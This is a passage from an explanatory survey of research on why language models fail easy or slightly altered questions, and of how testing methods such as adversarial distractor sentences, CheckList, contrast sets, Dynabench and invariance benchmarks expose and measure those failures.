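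These experiments showed that accuracy depended on how likely the text was. Because they varied the test questions but not the training, we can only infer that next-word prediction is the cause. The inference is fairly strong, because the researchers derived their predictions from the way models are trained before they ran the tests.

Extra training in reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% and 100%), though it used many more tokens. But when the researchers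 made sorting harder by using only words starting with "i", o1 did worse at reverse alphabetical order than at the usual order. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) also reports that working step by step helps with shift ciphers but leaves models far from perfect.

More recent evidence is less direct and mixed. *MatheMagic* (2025) gives models examples of arithmetic with altered rules and asks them to apply those rules. Small models often gave the ordinary arithmetic answer, even after many examples, and the larger Qwen2.5 32B adapted only partly.

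*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on findings from policy research, and the models were no more accurate on famous studies than on obscure ones. They got only 39% on a well-known experiment in which fining parents for collecting their children late from daycare led to more lateness, mainly because the result is counter-intuitive. This counts against the idea that models do well on whatever they have read about most often. The results still fit with a preference for likely text, because a sentence saying that fines reduce lateness may be more likely than one saying the opposite, however famous the experiment is.

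### Why letters are hard to see

Some failures on easy questions may come from how text is split up before a model processes it. A person reading "strawberry" sees ten letters, but a language model receives tokens, perhaps one each for "str", "aw" and "berry". Each token is an entry in a numbered list. If "berry" is number 5,317, you can't tell from that number that the word contains two r's. The model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training, and any knowledge of spelling has to come from the training text.

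This popular explanation for why models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" can't be complete. *Embers of Autoregression* tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could spell 1,000 words that are each a single token, and both got at least 99.8% right, so they knew how nearly all the words were spelled.

Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, found that tokenization affects some letter tasks more than others. They tested seven models, none newer than 2024, on strings of four to ten characters. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time but found the position of its last occurrence only 32% of the time. The number of tokens in a word barely correlated with counting accuracy (−0.05 on average). Accuracy tended to be lower when the letter occurred more often (−0.31) or the word was longer (−0.21). When models had to find the first occurrence of a letter, they tended to do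 worse if the token containing it was long (−0.23). Long tokens may therefore obscure a letter's position more than its count.

These correlations are modest, and earlier studies disagree about how important tokens are. Some of those studies split words into letters by inserting extra characters, which also made the text longer and less like the models' training data.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) adds spelling information to the embeddings. This improved models of several sizes on standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection with spelling. Ordinary embeddings therefore leave out useful information, but a general improvement doesn't prove that this omission is why models miscount letters.

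Simple letter tasks could still cause errors in mid-2026. Kelly and colleagues tested questions for their exam on a panel of five or seven recent models, and kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Of the final 544 questions, 24 involve reordering, reversing or editing strings. The panel always included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, so this doesn't show that the strongest models have the same trouble.

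### The pull of a familiar puzzle

A model that knows a famous puzzle can get it wrong when one detail is changed. The nine models that Fascendini and colleagues tested did much worse on altered riddles than on real ones, and 91% of their errors on the altered ones came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. Looking for a trick is a good rule for riddles on the internet, where nearly all of them have one. Fascendini and colleagues accept that following this rule could be called rational, but point out that the models still failed to check whether the question needed a trick.

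To test whether memory was involved, they gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models could reproduce up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Stronger memory of a riddle went with 43% higher odds of solving the original and 24% lower odds of solving the altered version. Differences in riddle difficulty or model ability should instead move both odds in the same direction. This is good evidence that remembering a riddle makes a model worse at solving the altered version, although only training a model without the riddles could prove it.

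Other researchers found the same pattern in school problems and logic puzzles. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) pairs 158 mostly elementary problems with versions that change one small condition, and leading models scored about 60% lower on the altered versions. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Leading models were nearly perfect on the originals, but OpenAI's o3 got only 60% of the variants right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58% and Claude Sonnet 4 54%.

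The reasoning models of 2025 therefore still had this problem. The riddle experiment extends the evidence to 2026, but only for models answering without extended reasoning.

### Are the questions ambiguous?

An altered puzzle can easily have more than one reasonable answer. In one variant from *PHANTOM RECALL*, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting its fur wet, and the model has to explain how. The intended answer seems to be that the dog is bald, but rejecting the whole story could also be fair. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to narrow the possible answers. In the new version of this one, the model has to choose whether a frozen river or a bald dog is more likely.

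Ambiguity is a problem when people write such questions. Of 251 sets of questions that had passed a check on human volunteers, Kelly and colleagues threw out 115 because of ambiguity, incorrect answers or other faults. But ambiguity explains much less of the models' failure on questions that have been carefully checked. Another language model, Claude Fable 5.2, audited the models' wrong answers on the final exam and judged only 3% of them possibly correct or defensible, though it may have missed some. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only the intended answers to their riddles, but found that some other answers made sense and accepted those too. The models did better on the real riddles under both ways of marking, so ambiguity doesn't overturn that result.

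### Do models just need more time to reason?

More reasoning clearly helps with text, as the tests on o1 show, but it is harder to say how much it helps with altered puzzles. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues present this as a comparison between thinking and not thinking, but the two models also differ in their other training, which may account for part of the gap.

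More reasoning can also lead a model back to the familiar answer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) changes Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits by making the rabbits permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that no more rabbits would be born. A reasoning model rejected that answer as too trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary, and calculated the usual growth.

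*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* found that step-by-step reasoning multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 17 on ordinary cases but by only about 5 on counter-intuitive ones. A 20% chance of being right would rise to 81% on an ordinary case and 55% on a counter-intuitive one. The paper's explanation is that the first step of the reasoning starts from the intuitive answer, and later steps only partly correct it. This fits the results, but nobody has confirmed it by changing the first step.

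Extra reasoning also helped Kelly and colleagues' models far less on questions about images than on questions about text and symbols. Image questions account for most of the models' remaining errors. A model that has misread an image can't correct the mistake by reasoning longer from the wrong description.

### Do models have the ability but fail to use it?

The best models in Kelly and colleagues' exam were nearly always capable of the tasks they failed. The exam groups its questions into sets of four closely related ones. In 16 attempts at each set, the top five models always got at least one answer right, but they got all 16 right in only 86% of sets on average. *BrainBench* (2026) offers a similar explanation for failures on questions with an unstated physical constraint. Based on which questions the models got wrong, it conjectures that they know the relevant fact but don't use it when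 a more common pattern suggests another answer.

Experiments with changed prompts seem to support this. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the car wash question from 0% to 85%, over 20 attempts, by making it spell out the situation and the task first. But a better score on one question can mislead, as with the couch and the lamp, because the new prompt may only make the model more cautious in general. One prompt that Li and colleagues tried raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions where the hidden constraint applied, but the model became no better at distinguishing them from questions where it didn't. Only one of twelve such comparisons they planned in advance showed a real improvement.

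A model may have an ability but use it unevenly, and the other explanations could account for why. Shortcuts, a preference for likely text, and remembered puzzles could each keep the ability from appearing on some inputs. BERT is the clearest case. It could already tell subjects from objects, but it made little use of this on HANS until its training data included enough sentences where the shortcut failed.

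## How did researchers first expose failures that benchmarks missed?

From 2017 to 2021, researchers designed several tests to look for failures directly rather than rely on a random sample to include them. One of these tests, HANS, exposed BERT's reliance on word overlap. The models tested are now obsolete, but researchers still use most of the methods.

### A sentence that resembles the answer

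*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) used SQuAD, a benchmark of more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a stretch of text in the paragraph. The F1 score gives partial credit to an answer that shares some words with the right one. The best system at the time scored 84.7 out of 100, and people scored 91.2.

In one of the paragraphs, John Elway wins Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. A strong system correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The added sentence is about a different man, number and game, so the right answer is still Elway, but the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

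A program drafted these sentences by altering the question, replacing some words with their opposites and names and numbers with similar ones. It then chose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as a person's name, and combined it with the altered question to form a statement. Online workers corrected the grammar, and other workers removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer. This left up to five sentences per question, and the main test used whichever one led the system to give its worst answer.

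Adding a sentence to each passage lowered the average score of 16 published systems from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang studied four of the systems more closely and found that 96.6% of the new errors came from the added sentence. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because the test counts the worst of up to five attempts, so occasional slips lower the score. When the added sentence was picked at random, people scored 89.2.

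Jia and Liang retrained one system on paragraphs with a misleading sentence added at the end, and its score on such paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the added sentence to the start and used different fake answers, the system scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 without the extra training. It had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject fake answers like "Jeff Dean."

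### CheckList

Jia and Liang's test covers one weakness in one task. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a procedure for finding many weaknesses in almost any language task. They borrowed the approach from software testing, where testers often check how a program handles particular inputs without looking at its code.

The tester fills in a grid. Each row is an ability, and the suggested ones are vocabulary, synonyms and opposites, coping with typos, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, what pronouns refer to, who did what to whom, and logic. Each column is a type of test:

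- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known answers that all need the same ability.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect is known. If someone adds "You are lame" to a tweet, the system should not rate the tweet as more positive.

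Minimum functionality tests are modelled on the small "unit tests" that programmers write for each part of a program. Invariance and directional tests come from metamorphic testing, which *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces back to 1998. You can know that a long number and its negative have the same square without knowing what that square is. Similarly, a tester can run an invariance test on thousands of real, unlabelled tweets.

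Templates produce many inputs at once. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" with four negations, five verbs and ten things gives 4 × 5 × 10 = 200 sentences. To make word lists quickly, the CheckList software uses a language model to suggest words for a blank, and the tester picks the suitable ones.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on three commercial systems that judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. These are some of the failure rates from November 2019:

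| Test, with an example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain opinion: "I despised that aircraft" | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% |
| Typo: "thanks" becomes "thakns" | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Different place: "Cuba" becomes "Canada" | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Added insult: "You are lame" | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| Changed opinion: "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% |
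| Negated criticism: "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

An average score hides results like the one in the last row, and even a separate score for negated sentences could have missed it. A version of BERT got 91.5% of the negated sentences in an ordinary benchmark right, but it failed 84.8% of the sentences with the negation at the end. Presumably most negated sentences in the benchmark were of a kind that BERT could handle, or had other words that gave the answer away.

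A CheckList failure rate applies only to the sentences in that test. Microsoft can't use it alone to estimate how many of its customers' texts the system gets wrong, because that also depends on how often people write such sentences. A pass also applies only to the sentences tested. The three systems passed a simple fairness test with sentences like "I am a black woman", but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove they are fair.

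### Does CheckList help people find bugs?

Ribeiro and colleagues first tried it with the Microsoft team behind the system in the table. The team already tested its system on public benchmarks and on its own collections of examples, including some for negation. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 of them, and found many bugs it hadn't known about. Some of the tests were also new to Ribeiro and colleagues, such as hashtags that run words together ("#IHateYou") and implied negation ("I wish it was good"). There was no comparison group, so part of the benefit may have come from spending five hours on concentrated testing.

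The second study did have one. Eighteen people with experience in language processing spent two hours testing a version of BERT that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. One group had no help, another had the list of abilities, and the third had the list and the templates. The figures are averages per person:

| Group | Tests written | Inputs per test | Bugs worth fixing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
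| No help | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198.0 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list. Templates multiplied the number of inputs by about 40 but raised the number of bugs found per person only from 5.5 to 6.2, a difference that could easily be luck with six people in each group. The harder part of testing therefore seems to be thinking of what to test. The participants themselves judged which bugs were worth fixing, but an outsider who rated the same bugs came to nearly identical totals. The work won Ribeiro and colleagues the best-paper award at the 2020 meeting of ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

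### A small checklist for negation

Anyone with access to a chatbot can fill in one row of the grid. This version uses two-sentence stories:

| Type of test | What to ask | The model passes if it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "Ana is a nurse. Ben is a cook. Who is not a nurse?" | Ben |
| Invariance | The same, with "They both live in Leeds." before the question | The same name as before |
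| Directional expectation | The original text without "not" | The other name |

Ten pairs of names and ten pairs of jobs give 100 stories, or 300 questions across the three tests. Half of the questions should be about the first person's job and half about the second's. Otherwise, a model that always picks the second name would get a perfect score on the first test. Each question needs a new chat so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Asking the 100 original questions twice would also show how many answers change even though the question is the same.

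Comparing the first and third tests is the most useful. If a model gives the right name without "not" and the wrong name with it, negation probably caused the error. If it is wrong both times, it may not have followed the story at all.

A version of BERT that scored 93.2 on SQuAD failed every case of a CheckList test similar to the first one. Recent chatbots may well pass all three tests. But by the rule of three, a chatbot that answered 100 out of 100 questions of this form correctly could still have a failure rate of up to 3% on them. The next step would be to separate the negation from the word it affects, as in "I wouldn't say, given how busy the week was, that Ana is a nurse."

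### Contrast sets

A system that calls every text positive will pass an invariance test, because its answer never changes. Jia and Liang distinguish oversensitive systems, which change their answers when they shouldn't, from overly stable ones, which keep their answers when they should change them. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) targets overly stable systems.

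To make a contrast set, an expert takes an item from an existing test and edits it just enough to change the right answer. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four words describe the talks. Changing the ending to "with great urgency" makes it describe the demanding instead. The original and its edited versions share nearly all their words, so any shortcut based on those words gives the same answer for all of them.

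Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten benchmarks and tested a strong model on each. Consistency is the share of sets in which the model got the original and every edited version right:

| Task | Score on the original test | Score on edited items | Consistency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Judge whether an argument is for or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
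| Answer yes or no to a question about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Answer questions about the numbers and dates in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Judge whether a sentence about two photos is true | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Find which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

On the film reviews, the model was wrong on 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edited versions, which adds up to 22.0%. It made at least one error in 22.2% of the pairs, so the two kinds of error almost never occurred in the same pair. This suggests that the model usually went wrong by giving two opposite reviews the same verdict.

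To check whether the edited items were just harder, members of the research team who had not written them took four of the tests. They scored almost the same on both versions of the film review test (94.3 and 93.9). Their largest drop on any of the four was 6.8 points, compared with 15.1 for the model on the same test.

Most edits took an expert one to three minutes, so 1,000 of them took 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues advise writing the edits without looking at a model's answers, because otherwise the set will reflect that model's quirks. They also say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that an error proves the model has not fully learned the task, but a perfect score can't prove that it has, since nobody can write every possible edit.

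### Dynabench

Facebook, now Meta, launched the website Dynabench in September 2020 with the announcement *Introducing Dynabench*. A visitor writes an input meant to fool a current model and immediately sees the model's answer. If the model is wrong, other people check whether the visitor's own answer is right. Researchers then train a new model on the collected examples, and the next round of visitors tries to fool that one.

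Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, reported the results for the first four tasks. The error rate is the number of confirmed model errors divided by the number of examples people wrote:

| Task | Examples | Confirmed error rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Does one sentence imply another? | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Answer questions about a passage | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Is a text positive, negative or neutral? | 19,975 | 35.0% |
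| Is a text hate speech? | 41,255 | 43.9% |

These rates measure how easily people can deliberately fool a model, and they depend on who is trying. In an earlier project on the first of these tasks, online workers fooled the models in later rounds less than one time in ten. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to do much better.

The main advantage of having people write test items against a particular model is that they can write new ones when models improve, so the test doesn't go out of date. Repeated rounds can also make models better. After four rounds, one hate speech model scored 94% on a separate set of tests that other researchers had written.

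Dynabench has several drawbacks, most of which Kiela and colleagues discuss. People trying to fool a model write unnatural text. They may also all concentrate on one weakness, so that later models forget what earlier ones had learned. Kiela and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the items from every round, as programmers keep old tests. Each example in the earlier project cost about a dollar to write and check, compared with 50 to 64 cents in two ordinary benchmarks. That cost should rise as models get harder to fool.

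### Finding a failure is not measuring how often it happens

Suppose a model fails one request in 10,000. Someone who searches through a million requests will find about 100 failures, and the model will score zero on a test made of them. A model that fails a hundred times as often would also score zero on a test made from its own failures. The search proves that the failures exist and may help developers fix them, but the score doesn't show how often users will encounter one.

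Jia and Liang's results show how much the search for damaging text matters. The four systems they studied most closely averaged about 76 on the original paragraphs, 43 with a randomly chosen distracting sentence added, and 31 with the worst of up to five such sentences. The 12-point drop from 43 to 31 came entirely from choosing the worst sentence. In another test, a program tried word after word to build the most damaging string of ten words, without regard for grammar, and the same systems' average fell to 7.

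Estimating how often a model fails in actual use requires knowing each kind of input's share of all requests and the model's failure rate on that kind.

CheckList can roughly estimate how often a model fails on a type of sentence, if its templates resemble what people write. Only records of actual use can show how often people write such sentences. In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, Amazon's model failed on every sentence with the negation at the end. If one customer text in 1,000 had that form, these failures would add 0.1 percentage points to the model's overall failure rate. If one in 20 did, they would add 5 points.

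For some purposes, the failure rate is not what matters most. A single confirmed failure disproves the claim that a model always handles negation correctly. Attackers also search for a system's failures, so tests that search for them are closer to what the system will face under attack.

### Bowman's objection

Jia and Liang's work was the first example that Bowman gave of "underclaiming", the habit of citing old systems' failures as limits of the technology. The scores of later models on the same questions had improved a lot:

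| Model | Year | Original paragraphs | Random distracting sentence | Worst distracting sentence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReasoNet (best of the original 16) | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

In two years, the shortfall from a perfect score on the worst sentences fell from 61 points to 31. Yet a prize-winning paper from 2020 cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None tested a model newer than summer 2019, and five tested only BERT. Readers of that literature would have compared the successes of the newest models with the failures of much older ones.

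Bowman also objects to tests like those built with Dynabench. If a test includes only items that a certain model got wrong, that model will score zero and similar models will do badly, however capable they are. Even a careful person could score zero on a test made this way, because people disagree about some answers and a tester could collect only the questions on which that person was in the minority.

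Bowman is right that a 2017 result can't establish how a 2021 model behaves, let alone a 2026 one. But the table shows that the weakness was still there in 2019, when a random distracting sentence lowered XLNet-Base's score by 12 points, compared with 3.4 for people. Some weaknesses have lasted much longer, such as the trouble with negation that Yoon and colleagues found in 2026 models. An old failure is therefore a good reason to test a new model for the same weakness, but the test is still needed to find out whether the new model has it.

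Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current models, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

### What researchers still use in 2026

Invariance tests are probably the most widely used of these methods, because they are easy to run and need no answer key. *Brittlebench* is a recent example. Terragni and colleagues collected 191 changes with a known effect from earlier research and ran 36 of them on three language models, in about 560,000 tests. The models failed 18% of the tests on average. The researchers then checked 937 failures by hand and found that about 62% were real. The rest were false alarms, for example because the change had altered the meaning of the text or because both answers were acceptable. If the same share holds for all the failures, the true failure rate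 is about 11%. *LLMORPH* (2026) reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the change and the task. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists false alarms as a major unsolved problem. Bowman's rule also applies here, because the models tested were GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, which are far behind the best models of 2026.

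Researchers still use contrast sets, mostly under other names, as in the altered riddles and the couch and lamp questions. The pages of gibberish that Zhang and colleagues put before their questions resemble Jia and Liang's meaningless strings of words, but Zhang and colleagues didn't search for the most damaging gibberish. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites Jia and Liang's work as a forerunner but uses trick questions to find out when people should rely on a model's answer and when on their own.

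The problem that Dynabench was meant to solve has become worse. Tests expected to stay difficult for years now do so for only months, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, took over the Dynabench website, whose users have contributed more than 500,000 examples. Outside Dynabench, language models now write some of the examples. In *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), a model writes candidates for a set of difficult examples. It receives a sentence and writes a second one that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither.

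Kelly and colleagues combined two older methods in their exam. They selected questions that a current model fails, as on Dynabench, and wrote close variants of each, as in a contrast set. For 315 of their 321 starting questions, they found four variants that some model failed, which shows how reliably a determined search succeeds even against the models of 2026. None of the 18 models they later scored had helped to select the questions, so Bowman's guaranteed zero does not apply. The scores are still probably lower than they would be on a random sample of equally easy questions, because the selection removed every question that all the models on the panel had answered correctly each time.

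## Does changing the wording of a question still change the answer?

The best-known invariance test of recent years, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 school arithmetic questions from GSM8K into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. Across the 25 models tested, changing the numbers hurt scores more than changing the names. New numbers lowered most models' scores, though GPT-4o's hardly changed. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer cut scores by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, argued that claims like this need more careful statistical analysis. Długosz (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically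 Earnest*, retested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new numbers tended to be larger than the originals, which made the sums harder and accounted for the change in four of those eight models.

Adding an irrelevant clause caused a much bigger drop, from 94.9% to 63.0% for GPT-4o. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats that test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new clauses. With all of them included, the drop was about as large as before. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be clearly irrelevant. One that it kept mentioned that some of the boys in a question were siblings of some of the girls. One that it rejected gave last month's sale price for an item, which a reader could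 easily take as the price to use. On the 117 questions, the three models lost at most 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A sample that small could miss a real loss of a few points, but most of the original drop seems to come from questions where using the extra fact was reasonable.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle called the Alice in Wonderland problem. Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. Every number in this puzzle is seven or less, so large numbers can't explain a failure on it. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is always M + 1, however many brothers she has.

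In the puzzle's four main versions, Alice has three brothers and six sisters (answer 7), two sisters and four brothers (3), four sisters and one brother (5), or four brothers and one sister (2). The versions differ only in the numbers and in whether the puzzle mentions brothers or sisters first. Nezhurina and colleagues gave each model each version at least 30 times, with several different instructions about how to answer.

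GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. Its average over the four versions was 48%, far from its score on either of these. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged 59% and 51%, and their scores varied similarly between versions. Most of the other ordinary models stayed below 40%, and some never gave a correct answer. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would not have helped, because the most common answer was wrong on the versions with low scores.

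Nezhurina and colleagues then looked for simpler explanations. Perhaps the models misread the numbers, or didn't understand families. To find out, they kept the sentence about Alice's brothers and sisters and changed only the question:

| Control question | What it requires | Answer for N brothers and M sisters |
|---|---|---:|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | Seeing that the sisters share their brothers | N |
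| How many siblings does Alice have? | Adding the two numbers | N + M |
| How many girls are there in total? | Counting Alice as a girl | M + 1 |

Models that had scored close to zero on the original puzzle did well on these, and the swings between versions mostly disappeared. The models could therefore read the numbers, add them and follow basic family relations. The question about girls even has the same answer as the original. The original also requires looking at the family from the brother's side, where Alice is one of the sisters. It isn't very surprising that a weak model misses this, but it is much stranger that GPT-4 got it right nearly always with one set of numbers and hardly ever with another.

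Once the puzzle became public in May 2024, good scores on it were harder to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out that June and solved all four versions nearly every time, but it did badly on a variant that Nezhurina and colleagues had not yet published. In the variant, Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The researchers suspected that the original puzzle had leaked into the training data. To test whether a leak could have this effect, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original. Its scores rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original versions but stayed low on the variant. A leak could therefore explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results, but this is not certain, because the model came out only about a month after the puzzle.

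For reasoning models, they used newer variants to reduce the risk of leaks. One replaces the brothers and sisters with male and female friends, and adds that all the people mentioned are friends with each other and have no other friends. The extra sentence also rules out half-siblings and other complications. These are some of the scores, next to those on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems:

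| Model | MATH-500 (%) | Friends puzzle (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 58.8 |
| o1-mini | 90.0 | 52.9 |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 90.0 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3 | 0.3 |

Reasoning clearly helped. On the friends puzzle and two harder ones, even the largest ordinary models averaged below 20%, while most of the larger reasoning models averaged between 30% and 60%. Many of the reasoning models still did much better on some versions of a puzzle than on others. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview averaged above 70% and varied little between versions, although Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that these two models had seen similar puzzles in training.

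The puzzles are all closely related, which the researchers name as a key limitation. A model could be unreliable on this one family of questions and steady on most others. The main models also date from January 2025 or earlier. The study is best read as showing that a model can score above 90% on competition mathematics and still depend heavily on irrelevant details of an easy question.

### Typos, quotation marks and emotional pleas

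*Brittlebench* covers far more questions. Romanou and colleagues made 15 kinds of edit to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. Six damage words or the spaces between them. Three pad the question with five extra characters at each end. Three add material, such as a persona for the model to adopt or an emotional phrase, and three reword the question.

A small invented example shows how to calculate their measure of brittleness, the within-question share of the variance. A model answers four questions in four wordings each, and 1 stands for a right answer:

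| Question | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Reworded | Share right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

If a share p of a set of answers is right, the variance of the set is p(1 − p). Here nine of the 16 answers are right, so p is 0.5625 and

total variance = 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246

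The same formula gives the variance within each question. It is zero for questions 1 and 4, where the wording makes no difference, so

variance within questions = (0 + 0.1875 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.109

The remaining 0.137 is the variance between the four shares in the last column. It reflects that question 4 is harder for this model than question 1. Brittleness is 0.109/0.246, or 44%.

Romanou and colleagues put this figure at roughly half for most of the open-weight models and above 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of a total that shrinks as a model improves. Suppose a model gets 99 out of 100 questions right in every wording and the last one right in half of them. Its accuracy is 99.5% and wording affects its result on only one question, but its brittleness is 50%. Romanou and colleagues see something like this in MMLU and GPQA,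 where wording accounted for more than half of the variance. They think many models now have about the same amount of the knowledge these benchmarks test, so sensitivity to wording makes up more of the remaining variance.

The points lost are easier to interpret. Without any edits, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 78.6% on the six benchmarks and GPT-5 averaged 74.0%. This is how much each edit cost them, with a minus sign for a gain:

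| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 (points lost) | GPT-5 (points lost) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Short common words deleted | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Words merged | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Words split | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Spaces at both ends | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Blank lines at both ends | −1.0 | 0.1 |
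| Persona | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Emotional phrase | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Added explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| New vocabulary | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| New sentence structure | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Free rewording | −0.1 | 4.6 |

Claude Opus 4.5 did well under every edit except damage to the words and spacing, and rewording barely changed its average score. GPT-5 lost at least 3.5 points under every edit except padding. A lucky run on the original questions probably doesn't explain this uniform loss, because GPT-5 scored about as well on the three padded versions as on the original.

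Romanou and colleagues' summary shows larger losses than this table because it gives only the most harmful edit in each group. The most harmful edit to words and spacing lowered scores by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, while the averages over the six edits are 3.2 and 5.5. Their headline loss of about 21% comes from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, when its questions were enclosed in quotation marks. The losses also varied a lot between benchmarks. When recalculated with different mixes of the six benchmarks, GPT-5's loss from the worst edit to words or spacing ranged from 4 to 17 points.

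The results also depend on the test settings. Each word had a 50% chance of containing a typo, far higher than in most people's writing, so the typo results apply to very messy text. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which many testers choose to save computing power. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that this setting understates what the model can do.

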